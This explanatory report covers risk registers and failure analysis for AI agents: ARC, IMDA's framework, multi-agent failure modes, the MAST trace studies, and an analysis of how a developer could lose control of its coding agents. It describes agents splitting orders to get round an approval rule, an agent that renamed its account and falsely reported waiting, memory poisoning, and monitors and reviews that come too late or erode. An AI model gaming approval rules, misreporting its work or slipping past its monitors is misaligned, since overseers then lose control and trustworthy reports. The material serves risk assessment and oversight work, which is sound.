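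A low score may also depend on an existing safeguard. The research agent's developers give a likelihood score of 1 to the risk that users' text alters the agent's standing instructions, because markers separate that text from the instructions. The risk then falls below the threshold, so the team no longer has to adopt the safeguards listed for it, which include those markers. A developer who later removes the markers to simplify the code would get no warning. The register should keep dropped risks and the reasons for their low scores, so that somebody rescores a risk when its reason no longer holds.

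Scoring dozens of risks by hand is slow. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes software in which a language model identifies an agent's capabilities and proposes a score and an explanation for each risk, which people then review. In a small pilot at GovTech, all participants said the software took less than half the time of a manual assessment, and they rated its accuracy 4.4 out of 5. But they had already seen the software's scores when they judged them, which may have influenced their ratings. One participant found that the software had missed a capability, which is more serious than a wrong score because all the risks attached to that capability are left out of the assessment.

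### Why the counts don't match the register

The coding agent cannot have 48 applicable risks if the register has only 46 entries. The register in the paper's appendix also has 46, although the main text refers to risks numbered 53 and 54. Khoo and colleagues most likely counted the risks in both examples from an earlier, longer draft and did not update the totals when they shortened it.

Their text contains a clue to what they removed. They write that the coding agent has double the research agent's number of capability risks. The rest of each total consists of general risks, which come from components and design and apply to every agent. If *g* is the number of general risks and "double" is exact, then

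48 − *g* = 2 × (38 − *g*), so *g* = 28.

The current register has only 18 general risks. Adding ten capability risks for the research agent and 19 for the coding agent gives totals of 28 and 37. The shortening therefore seems to have removed about ten general risks and left the capability risks nearly unchanged. The appendix's detailed assessment of the research agent has the expected 28 rows, although one risk appears twice and another is missing. Nine of the rows pass the thresholds.

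The conference version of July 2026 leaves out the appendices and refers readers to the website, but Khoo and colleagues kept the old totals in the text. The discrepancy doesn't affect the method. A team that adopts the register should start from the 46 entries online and record the date it copied them.

### Three levels of safeguards, and what remains

The online register recommends 88 safeguards at three levels. Organisations must adopt *cardinal* safeguards (level 0) as they are. They should adopt *standard* ones (level 1) or adapt them meaningfully, and *best practice* ones (level 2) are for high-risk systems. The entry for poisoned memory has one of each:

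- **Level 0:** lists of the kinds of information that the agent may and may not save.
- **Level 1:** a filter that blocks known types of unsafe content.
- **Level 2:** a log of every change to the memory and where it came from.

The refund agent shows why a team can't start at level 0 and stop when it runs out of time. A stranger's false note that a return has passed inspection would probably get past both the lists and the filter, because the agent needs to save notes about inspections and this one looks harmless. The log would at least show where the note came from, and the shop's own rule on who may write such notes would stop it.

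GovTech's guide for developers is more flexible about what organisations "must" adopt. It recommends a comply-or-explain approach, which lets a team depart from a safeguard if it gives a reason. This is sensible because not every safeguard suits every agent, but the central team needs time to read the explanations.

Next, the team decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. GovTech offers guiding questions but no standard template, because the answer depends heavily on the agent. The fact-checker's developers identified three residual risks: sophisticated prompt injection, early errors that spread through later steps, and unreliable sources that look authoritative. They planned to watch for unusual activity, collect user feedback, and begin with small pilots in which subject experts check the answers.

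Khoo and colleagues mention two common reasons for residual risk. A filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one, and two capabilities can be dangerous together even if each seems acceptable alone. The second matters a great deal for ARC because developers using it look up risks one capability at a time, so they could miss a combination like the one behind the GitHub leak unless they also draw the data flows.

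### The rule that every entry needs evidence

Khoo and colleagues suggest that organisations keep only risks supported by academic research or industry case studies, and their own entries all meet this standard. Without such a rule, a central team could fill the register with hundreds of speculative combinations, and developers would stop reading it.

The rule allows some risks that have yet to occur, because a demonstration counts as evidence. Microsoft's experiment with the email assistant would have been enough to add memory poisoning to the register before anyone had used it in a real attack. But somebody must have studied the risk and published the result. Researchers are unlikely to study how one shop's retry rule interacts with one payment company's delays. They have more reason to publish a new attack, and a company whose staff approved bad decisions without reading them has good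 reason to keep quiet. The rule therefore probably favours attacks over ordinary failures inside organisations.

Lack of evidence can also lower the score of a risk already in the register. Khoo and colleagues give the research agent's risk of reproducing copyrighted material a likelihood of 2, partly because nobody had demonstrated it with web search agents. For a new kind of agent, this may only mean that few people have tried. They don't apply this reasoning to controversial content, which they give a 4 even without a systematic study because it is so easy to produce.

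In its guide, GovTech tells developers to look for risks outside the list by imagining the worst that could happen if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it. An organisation could put these risks in a separate watch list, noting what would move each into the main register. This seems better than deleting them, since the organisation may be least prepared for a severe risk with no history.

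An organisation can sometimes produce evidence for a risk itself. The shop's developer could run a copy of the refund agent against a fake payment service that takes eight minutes to confirm. If the copy issues the refund twice, the double-refund risk has better support than many published risks, because the test used the shop's own instructions.

### How IMDA has organisations assess risk

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers guidance to any organisation that deploys agents. It reached version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework lists factors that make a failure more harmful or more likely, but it has no numbered register or rating scale. An organisation weighs these factors against the benefits before deciding whether to use an agent at all. The right-hand column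 applies the factors to the refund agent.

| Affects | Factor | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Tolerance for error | Low, since it pays out money |
| Impact | Access to sensitive data | Names, addresses and orders |
| Impact | Access to external systems | It sends orders to a payment company |
| Impact | Scope of actions | It can pay up to £200 by itself |
| Impact | Reversibility | The shop can't recall a payment |
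| Likelihood | Autonomy | It follows a written policy but decides claims itself |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Few steps, but some need judgement |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external systems | Anyone can send it an email |
| Likelihood | Agent provided or run by an outside party | The shop runs the agent but rents the model |
| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent |

External systems affect both ratings because they give the agent more ways to do harm and attackers more ways to reach it. The last two factors are new in version 1.5. Reversibility is a useful addition to ARC, whose impact criteria omit it. The refund agent might wrongly pay £60 or wrongly withhold £60, but the shop can correct only the second mistake by itself.

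One of IMDA's case studies describes Dayos, a Singapore company that builds agents for business software and replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores determined how much the agent was allowed to do.

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
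|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to live software, security settings or permissions | Nothing |

Access requests look misplaced in the first group. Dayos treats them as fully reversible, but revoking someone's access to a salary file doesn't help if they have already read it. The user who confirms the agent's action may also be the person who wants the access. Dayos doesn't let the agent change permissions, so perhaps the first group includes only minor access requests, but the line between those and permission changes needs a precise definition. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rate.

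The question about human review is worth reusing. Since the shop can't recall a refund, it might want a clerk to approve every one. Checking 2,000 refunds a month at a minute each would take about 33 hours, and the clerk would probably soon stop reading them carefully. Requiring approval only for refunds above £100 would take much less time, but the ledger check would still have to catch double payments below that amount.

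Another of IMDA's case studies describes how the drug company MSD handles agents built into software it buys from other companies. Each supplier tests its agent within its own product, but may not have tested every action the agent can take in other companies' products. MSD can't repair a supplier's agent, so it limits how far a mistake can spread by confining each agent to its supplier's platform by default. If the shop's accounting software gained an agent, the same rule would keep it out of the mailbox and the payment service until the shop had tested the connection.

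### How much ARC captures beyond the technology

ARC's elements all describe the system, but the register still includes some organisational causes. Overly broad permissions, insufficient monitoring and vague instructions all have entries, and they usually result from somebody's decision. The register also includes ecosystem causes where they enter through a model or a tool, such as compromised models and poisoned tools. One of its safeguards is a binding agreement that the model's supplier will not train on the organisation's data.

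However, the entries don't record who made the decision behind a failure. GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* describes a customer service agent that refunds every complaint without checking it, because this raises its "resolution rate". GovTech classifies this as agent failure. In practice, a manager may well have chosen that measure, and a better model might raise the rate even more effectively. The measure itself has to change, and a developer may not have the authority to change it.

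Some causes don't correspond to any element. None of the 46 entries is about staff who approve an agent's work without reading it, people who lose the skill to do the work themselves, or a supplier that goes out of business. Yet some of the scores depend on how people behave. Khoo and colleagues give poor alignment of the research agent's model an impact of only 2, because a person checks the output, but they give unqualified advice a 4, because users are likely to trust it. If users do trust the output, the rating of 2 is too low.

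IMDA covers much of this. It warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before, and recommends monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. It also suggests how to divide responsibilities among leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and what to settle in contracts with outside companies. Khoo and colleagues present ARC as a technical framework, and GovTech describes it as "not comprehensive". ARC's limited scope becomes a problem if an organisation treats the 46 entries as its whole register.

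The double refund shows what would be lost. The element could be the instructions, because they contain the retry rule. The failure mode is harder to choose, because nobody attacks the agent and nothing breaks. GovTech counts vague instructions as agent failure and inadequate resources as malfunction, so either category could be stretched to fit. None of the nine hazards is simply a loss of money, and the closest is probably application failure.

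An entry like this would lead a developer to the retry rule but would not show anyone that no clerk was doing the evening check. It would include the slow confirmations only if the team happened to choose malfunction as the failure mode. The shop can keep ARC's three parts and add two fields, one listing every known cause and one naming the person or company able to remove each cause. The head of customer service would then see the missing check, and whoever negotiates with the payment company would know to ask for a "pending" message.

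## Failures among several agents inside one organisation

The kitchenware shop could look up its refund agent in a list like ARC because one agent did the whole job. Suppose the shop now uses five agents, one each to read the customer's email, find the order, apply the refund policy, send the payment instruction and reply to the customer. The shop could keep an accurate risk register for each agent and still miss the failures that arise between them.

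Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their report, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, predates the 2026 framework that also covers agents belonging to different organisations. The 2025 report assumes that one organisation configures and deploys all the agents. It covers how to find failures and estimate their likelihood, but leaves the organisation to assess their impact and decide how to treat them.

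### Five steps and three reviewers

Suppose each of the five agents does its step correctly for 95 per cent of claims. Suppose also that a mistake at any step spoils the refund, that no later agent corrects it, and that mistakes at different steps are independent. The share of refunds that go right is then

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774.

At 2,000 refunds a month, about 450 go wrong, though each agent's register lists only 100 mistakes. Longer tasks fail much more often. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that an agent with 99 per cent accuracy at each step has a 36.6 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

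Assuming that the agents make mistakes independently is fairly pessimistic here. If the same badly written emails confuse all five agents, their mistakes fall on the same claims, and as many as 95 per cent of refunds could still be correct. Reviewers who make the same mistakes, however, let more errors through than independent reviewers would.

Suppose three agents check each refund and the shop follows the majority. Each reviewer is wrong about 5 per cent of claims. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

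3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

or about 15 refunds a month. If the reviewers always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they run on one model that misreads a clause in the policy, the majority is wrong about 5 per cent of claims, or 100 a month. The second and third reviewers then add nothing but cost.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose one claim in a hundred hits a blind spot that all three reviewers share, and their other errors are independent. Each reviewer is still wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the majority is wrong about 1.5 per cent of the time, twice as often as with fully independent errors. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring the majority's error rate below 1 per cent.

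Patel and colleagues at Lyzr, an agent software company, justify the independence assumption by giving each reviewer a different random seed. This varies a model's answers but doesn't add knowledge the model lacks. They also mix models from several suppliers, which should help more.

The reviewers' separate registers would look the same whether their errors were independent or shared. Each would list an error rate of 5 per cent, but none would record how often the reviewers are wrong together, which the shop needs to know.

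### The Gradient Institute's six failure modes

Reid and colleagues describe six ways a group of agents can fail. They use invented companies as examples because they had little data on real failures in July 2025.

A *cascading reliability failure* starts when one agent makes a mistake and the next agent accepts it as fact. Language models have uneven abilities, so an agent can analyse a market well and still misread a simple chart. For example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A human colleague would probably have questioned the tenfold jump.

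A *communication failure* can happen even when every message is true. For example, an agent managing an electricity grid might report that a substation is "stable". To an engineer, this means the substation is out of danger but can't yet carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and the substation fails again.

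*Monoculture collapse* comes from the shared blind spots in the calculation above. Five agents in a fraud detection system do different jobs, but all are versions of the same base model. When fraudsters find a phrasing that this model misclassifies, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Using models from several suppliers only partly helps, because those models may have learned from much of the same text.

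*Conformity bias* also produces false agreement, but through the agents' conversation. On a consulting firm's panel of strategy agents, one agent argues early for aggressive social media advertising. The others go along with it, and the final plan leaves out the trade shows and business partnerships that would have suited the product better. Collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others' would reduce conformity, but it wouldn't help with a monoculture, whose members give the same wrong answer separately.

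*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures from a forecasting experiment. In one, agents that criticised each other's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. In another, a chain of agents produced a confident forecast because the later agents hadn't checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

*Deficient theory of mind* means that an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do. For example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts that demand for retro games consoles will rise by 300 per cent. The inventory agent places huge orders based on the current price while the pricing agent raises that price by 250 per cent, and the consoles arrive just as customers stop buying them.

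*Mixed-motive dynamics* arise when agents have conflicting targets. For example, one agent has to keep a retailer's products in stock, and another has to limit the cash tied up in them. The cash agent delays orders, so the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits larger orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets while the company loses its bulk discounts. A more capable model might only find better ways around the approval rule, because the main cause is organisational. Somebody set two targets without deciding how to trade one off against the other.

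The six categories overlap. An analyst using STPA would describe the console case as missing feedback between two controllers, which may be more useful because it identifies a message that the pricing agent should send. The way the agents are arranged also affects which failures to expect. If one agent assigns all the work, its mistakes reach every other agent. Agents that discuss a shared problem as a group tend to conform, and conflicting targets are more likely where each department deploys its own agent.

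### Testing the agents together

Reid and colleagues suggest tests for each failure mode, including these:

| Failure mode | Test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading failure | Insert one wrong figure into an isolated copy of the system | The total cost, and how long a manager takes to trace the error |
| Communication failure | Vary the wording and permitted length of messages | How often the receiving agent asks about an ambiguous term |
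| Monoculture collapse | Give every agent the same unfamiliar cases | How often they all give the same wrong answer |
| Conformity bias | Show an agent false answers from its peers | How often it abandons a correct answer |
| Deficient theory of mind | Have each agent predict what the others will do next | How often the predictions are wrong |
| Mixed-motive dynamics | Simulate several months of purchasing | The company's profit alongside each agent's target |

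Most of these tests run the real agents in a simulated environment. The team should set up the agents exactly as it will deploy them, because a small change to an instruction can alter how the whole group behaves. It also has to repeat each run, since the same starting point can lead to different results.

Rare failures may never appear in ordinary runs. Red teaming provokes them by withholding information from one agent, breaking a tool or adding a faulty agent. The red team should be independent of the developers, who are under pressure to meet a deadline.

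Logs and messages help explain the results, but an agent's account of its own reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. The team can have people read the messages, or use a language model as a judge after checking a sample of its labels against human ones. Benchmarks can test the abilities each role depends on. For the forecasting agent, the team could write the same number as "105K", "105,000" and "105.000,00" and see which versions the agent misreads.

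Results also need a baseline, such as a human team or a single agent doing the whole job. Developers who have already built five agents can easily skip the comparison with a single agent. If one agent does as well, the organisation can give it the whole job and avoid the extra failure modes that come with dividing the work.

### Validity, from simulation to deployment

The shop can get a precise number from a test and still learn very little. Reid and colleagues therefore emphasise *validity*, meaning whether an assessment measures what it claims to measure and supports the conclusions people draw from it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned their report and published a page about it. That page, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), attributes the six failure modes to a lack of validity. This is a misreading, because in the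 report validity is a quality of the tests.

Suppose the shop gives its three reviewers 300 invented claims, and the majority is right every time. Reid and colleagues distinguish five types of validity, and each raises a doubt about this result:

- **Content validity:** The claims may leave out awkward cases, such as two parcels under one return number.
- **Criterion validity:** The result may not predict real mistakes. The shop could compare the reviewers' decisions with old refunds that a clerk has already checked.
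- **Construct validity:** The test may measure the wrong thing. If the team judges independence by how often the reviewers disagree in their messages, it may only be measuring how politely they write.
- **External validity:** Invented claims are probably tidier than real emails, so the result may not carry over.
- **Consequential validity:** If the shop drops the clerk's evening check because of this test, a misleading result could cost it a lot of money.

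The sample is also small. If the majority were wrong about 1 per cent of claims, it would still get through 300 independent claims without a mistake about one time in 20. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a *safety factor*, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. They give no figures for choosing the factor, and multiplying an observed rate of zero gives zero. Multiplying the 1 per cent that the test can't rule out would make more sense. With a factor of five, the shop would plan for a 5 per cent error rate until it had better evidence.

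Testing in stages gives better evidence, with each stage checking assumptions made in the one before. After the simulation, the shop could run the agents in a sandbox with copies of last year's emails and a fake payment service. This would show whether the invented claims were too tidy. In a pilot, the agents could then handle 100 real refunds a week, with a clerk checking every one. This would show how they cope with customers who write back. After full deployment, the shop would keep using the evening check to look for failures that the earlier stages missed.

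The sandbox and pilot results should broadly agree. If the majority of reviewers gets one claim in 1,000 wrong in the sandbox but one in 100 wrong in the pilot, the sandbox probably left out something important, and the shop should find out what before it expands the system. A pilot can also look better than the deployment that follows, because the people watching it may quietly fix problems between the agents.

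### The MAST study

Reid and colleagues reasoned mainly from research on models and from invented cases. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is instead based on records of agents at work. Later studies usually start from its list of failures, MAST.

"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" examines traces, which are records of agents' messages and actions, from seven popular multi-agent systems. The systems ran more than 200 tasks, such as writing software and solving mathematics problems. Expert annotators read about 150 traces closely, named the failures, and revised their definitions until they could apply them consistently. Agreement between annotators reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled a larger collection of more than 1,600 traces.

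The model's labels matched the experts' 94 per cent of the time, but agreement adjusted for chance was 0.77. The first figure overstates the model's skill because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so a labeller that usually answers "absent" will usually be right.

The shares below are percentages of all the failures labelled, and one run can contain several.

| Category | Failure mode | Share |
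|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8 |
| | Disobeys its role specification | 1.5 |
| | Repeats steps | 15.7 |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8 |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4 |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarts the conversation | 2.2 |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8 |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4 |
| | Withholds information | 0.85 |
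| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9 |
| | Acts differently from its stated reasoning | 13.2 |
| Verification (23.5%) | Stops too early | 6.2 |
| | Checks the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2 |
| | Checks the result incorrectly | 9.1 |

The category names can mislead. The largest entry under misalignment between agents is acting differently from stated reasoning, which a single agent can do. Withheld information and ignored input, which require a second agent, together make up less than 3 per cent.

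MAST also has no entry for monoculture collapse or mixed-motive dynamics. This is only weak evidence that they are rare. An annotator who reads one trace at a time can easily miss a blind spot shared by several agents, and short benchmark tasks give agents with conflicting targets little time to adapt to each other.

### What newer work supports

Failures of verification are still common. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the list to 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud software. It compared Google's Gemini 3 Flash with two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure across all three. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that consult a stronger model, also found many verification failures on coding tasks. Under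 one way of assigning the consultations, agents also often ignored the advice.

The shares in the table don't transfer so easily. Failed runs contained an average of 2.6 failure modes with Gemini, 4.7 with Kimi and 5.3 with GPT-OSS. Kimi acted differently from its stated reasoning in 92 per cent of its failed runs, even though it was working alone. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite unrelated to the threat modelling framework of the same name, also found that each model has its own characteristic ways of failing. If a company copies MAST's percentages into its register as likelihoods, it will be using figures from other people's agents, many of which ran on models that are now several generations old.

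A common failure mode does not necessarily do much harm. Repeated steps top MAST's list, but Sebin and colleagues found them in more than 90 per cent of Kimi's *successful* runs. An agent may repeat a measurement for good reason, for example to see whether a service has recovered. The distinction between harmless and fatal modes is still rough, since Sebin and colleagues, who include members of the MAST team, call incorrect verification the most prominent fatal flaw and later list it among the recoverable ones.

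Their advice on safeguards is more useful. They recommend that software outside the model require evidence, such as a cleared alert, before a task counts as finished. They report that in earlier MAST experiments, better prompts improved performance by at most about 15.6 per cent, while structural changes, such as fixed rules for when to stop, improved it by up to 53 per cent. For the shop, this means accepting "refund paid" only when the payment company's record shows it.

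### Where errors start, and what the list leaves out

MAST labels describe how a run failed but not where the first error occurred. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed multi-agent runs back to their origins. The first error typically appeared 18 per cent of the way through a run, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it.

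These figures support Reid and colleagues' account of agents that accept what they receive. However, a language model assigned the labels. The study also included only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence and still succeed.

In another trace that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A label such as "doesn't recognise when to stop" fits the end of this run, but a safeguard against endless waiting would not stop the agent from renaming accounts.

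Wang and colleagues also searched the text of 58 runs of one system for errors from the model supplier. In 26 runs, the supplier's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A team that looked only at the agents' reasoning would miss both the filter, which is an ecosystem cause, and the software that filled in an answer, which is a technical cause the team can fix.

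Ordinary software problems like these may be common. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) collected 1,196 failures from public GitHub discussions, including failures of single agents. About 63 per cent were of types with no counterpart in MAST, many of them involving tools, outside services or infrastructure. Developers may be more likely to report a broken connection than a bad plan, so the figure doesn't measure how often each failure happens, but it suggests that a register based only on MAST would have large gaps. *MAADBench* (2026) found different gaps and added categories for weak abilities in a single agent and for errors that spread from one agent to another.

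The labels are less certain than MAST's agreement score of 0.88 suggests, because the annotators had already refined the definitions together. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), agreement on the main type of failure was 0.62, even with only four types to choose from. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), agreement between annotators' first judgements was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was decisive. The studies used different statistics, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

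Language models have trouble with the finer distinctions too, according to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). They also overlook failures. When two people checked 45 traces for *MASIF* (2026), they found 21 failures that the model had missed, of which only five were found by both. The shop can reasonably use a model to pick out traces worth reading, but somebody should read a few of the others.

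### A row for the whole system

The three reviewers need a row that doesn't belong to any one of them. It might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | At least two reviewers approve the same wrong refund |
| Technical cause | All three run on one model and see the same summary of the claim |
| Organisational cause | The shop treats their agreement as proof, and nobody measures how often they are wrong together |
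| Ecosystem cause | Models from other suppliers may share the blind spot |
| Likelihood | 0.7 to 5 per cent of refunds, until the sandbox test narrows the range |
| Response | Give one reviewer the original email and a different supplier's model; have a clerk check a random sample, including unanimous decisions |
| Risk owner | Head of customer service |
| Test again when | Anyone changes a reviewer's model, instructions or tools |

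The range assumes that each reviewer misjudges 5 per cent of claims and treats every error as a wrongful approval, so it is slightly pessimistic. Each reviewer's register should link to this row, because a developer who moves one reviewer to a cheaper model might otherwise update only that agent's error rate and not notice that all three reviewers run on the same model again.

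## Organisational hazards when an AI developer uses its own coding agents

The kitchenware shop has a clerk check some of its agents' decisions in case the agents share a blind spot. This helps only if the clerk still reads carefully after months without problems. AI developers rely on the same kind of check on a much larger scale when their staff review software that the company's own coding agents write.

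Carlucci and colleagues study how a developer could lose control of this work. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They consider a generic developer, reconstructed from public documents, that already has sensible safeguards. Staff review code before it enters the shared codebase, software monitors the agents' sessions, and at least some agents run in restricted environments.

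The study uses three methods. It uses STECA to check whether the plan for controlling the agents is complete and consistent, and STPA to identify which commands could be unsafe. It uses FRAM to examine whether ordinary work can weaken safeguards even if every control works as intended.

### Duties without a named owner

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for analysing systems that are still mostly concepts. Fleming (2015) devised it in an MIT thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, and tried it on planned changes to American air traffic control. Older methods find little at the concept stage. Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, mention an early analysis that gave "Human error" as a possible cause, which would be true of almost any system. They consider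 STPA more useful later, when more of the design exists.

The analyst starts with a concept of operations, a document that describes who will run the system and how. For each action, the analyst notes who takes it, what it controls and what feedback it produces. The analyst then checks whether anything is missing, whether someone is responsible for each safety duty, and whether the controllers work together.

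AI developers don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, reports on individual models, and laws. Their model has 21 rows, one for each action, and they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in it. The public documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, and most of the gaps there concern whether a safeguard is strong enough. The gaps in governance are more basic:

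- **Actions with no named owner.** The documents don't say who maintains the policy on what a model may access, who assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, who can pause a model, or who reports incidents to the regulator. Californian law requires the risk assessment and the incident reports.
- **Rules that nobody is assigned to maintain.** Software enforces lists of permitted commands, access limits, restricted environments and security tests. The documents name no one who writes these rules or keeps them up to date. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may not notice that a hundred small exceptions have added up to wide access.
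- **Authority in one direction.** A senior safety officer can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody with matching authority to reduce a deployment.

The last finding applies only to models already in use. The documents don't name anyone who can pause such a model, but the study's table shows that the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The gap is still serious, because pausing a model is the decision a company is most likely to need to make in a hurry.

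Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in a company's public documents may not exist inside the company. They propose a second pass that compares each requirement with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marks the requirement as met, violated or unknown. They treat each unknown as something the developer should disclose.

Neglected documents can also be a hazard. Amazon reports that in one outage of its shopping site in early 2026, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and its systems let a user error spread too far. Even so, a wiki that an AI tool uses needs an owner, just as a list of permissions does.

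A small company can copy this part of the method in an afternoon by writing down, for every safeguard, who sets the rule, who updates it and who can suspend the agent. If only the head of customer service can suspend refunds, nobody can do so on a Sunday when that person is away.

### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues draw three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The engineer and the agent are also under the control of others, and all three ultimately affect the company's codebase. The six losses concern intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the codebase and infrastructure. Eight hazards can lead to them:

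1. The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
2. Its output enters the codebase without an effective independent check.
3. Software alone decides which critical monitoring data reach a person.
4. The safeguards don't match the model's abilities or autonomy.
5. The task goes beyond what the company has validated the agent for.
6. The agent works faster than its overseers can notice a problem and intervene.
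7. The model influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to evaluate it.
8. Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

A December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, which affected a single service in one region, illustrates the first hazard. According to The Stack, the *Financial Times* cited four employees who blamed Amazon's coding agent Kiro. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, and a spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used a role "with broader permissions than expected". Whichever account is right, excessive permissions are an organisational cause, and Amazon can limit them without settling how much the agent contributed. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is sensible but adds to reviewers' workload.

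One unsafe control action in the study is that the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced harmful output. According to Carlucci and colleagues, this can happen because the team sees the problem but has to wait for approval, or because the warning sits in a queue before anyone sees it. Where public documents give a figure, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. In that time, an agent that moves on to another task and acts every ten seconds would take about 180 more actions.

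Late alerts and slow approval need different remedies. A faster alert is of little use if approval takes an hour, and giving the person on duty authority to stop an agent doesn't help if the alert is late. A third option, included in the study's safety constraints, is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the overseers have caught up.

Stopping an agent quickly can also cause harm. In one of the study's scenarios, a false alarm stops an agent that was working normally, and colleagues then trust the safety team less the next time. The register should therefore record unnecessary stops as well as late ones.

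### How ordinary work wears safeguards down

Erik Hollnagel published the principles of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in 2004 and a full account in 2012. According to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, one principle is that good and bad outcomes come about in much the same way. People constantly adjust their work to conditions that the rules don't cover. These adjustments are usually why things go well, but sometimes several that are harmless on their own combine to cause an accident, an effect Hollnagel calls resonance.

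The analyst describes the work as functions. Each can have an input, an output, preconditions, resources, controls and time limits, and the output of one function often feeds another. Carlucci and colleagues use six functions:

| Function | Who or what performs it |
|---|---|
| Develop software with an agent | Developer |
| Write and run code | Agent |
| Add changes to the codebase | Automated tests and a human reviewer |
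| Monitor the agents | Software and analysts |
| Provide computing infrastructure | Platform engineers |
| Set policies and permissions | Leadership, safety and security staff |

Policies shape each of the first four functions, so a lax policy weakens them all at once. In the third function, the reviewer must weigh the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the review rules and the monitoring software's risk score, which may arrive after the reviewer has decided. Carlucci and colleagues use this structure to derive four patterns by which safeguards can erode.

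**Correlated drift.** Over months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that never caught anything, and leave review rules unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision has a good reason, but the same pressure to work faster pushes all of them in the same direction. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of faulty changes, and drift raises this to 20 per cent. The share that gets past all three rises from

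0.1³ = 0.001 to 0.2³ = 0.008.

Each team sees its own miss rate double, while the company lets through eight times as many faults.

It can be reasonable to accept a less thorough check so that people keep using it. OpenAI trained its automated code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would catch somewhat fewer faults, because people stop using a slow or noisy tool. The danger is that the monitoring team and the staff who set permissions make similar concessions in the same year without telling each other.

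**A model upgrade** can change agents' behaviour immediately, while the monitoring and review rules are still designed for the old model. This is probably the easiest hazard to manage, because the company knows the upgrade date in advance.

**Agent-written code as the baseline.** Agents read the existing codebase before they add to it. As they write a larger share of it, the tests and documentation increasingly reflect their judgement, and their habitual mistakes start to look normal.

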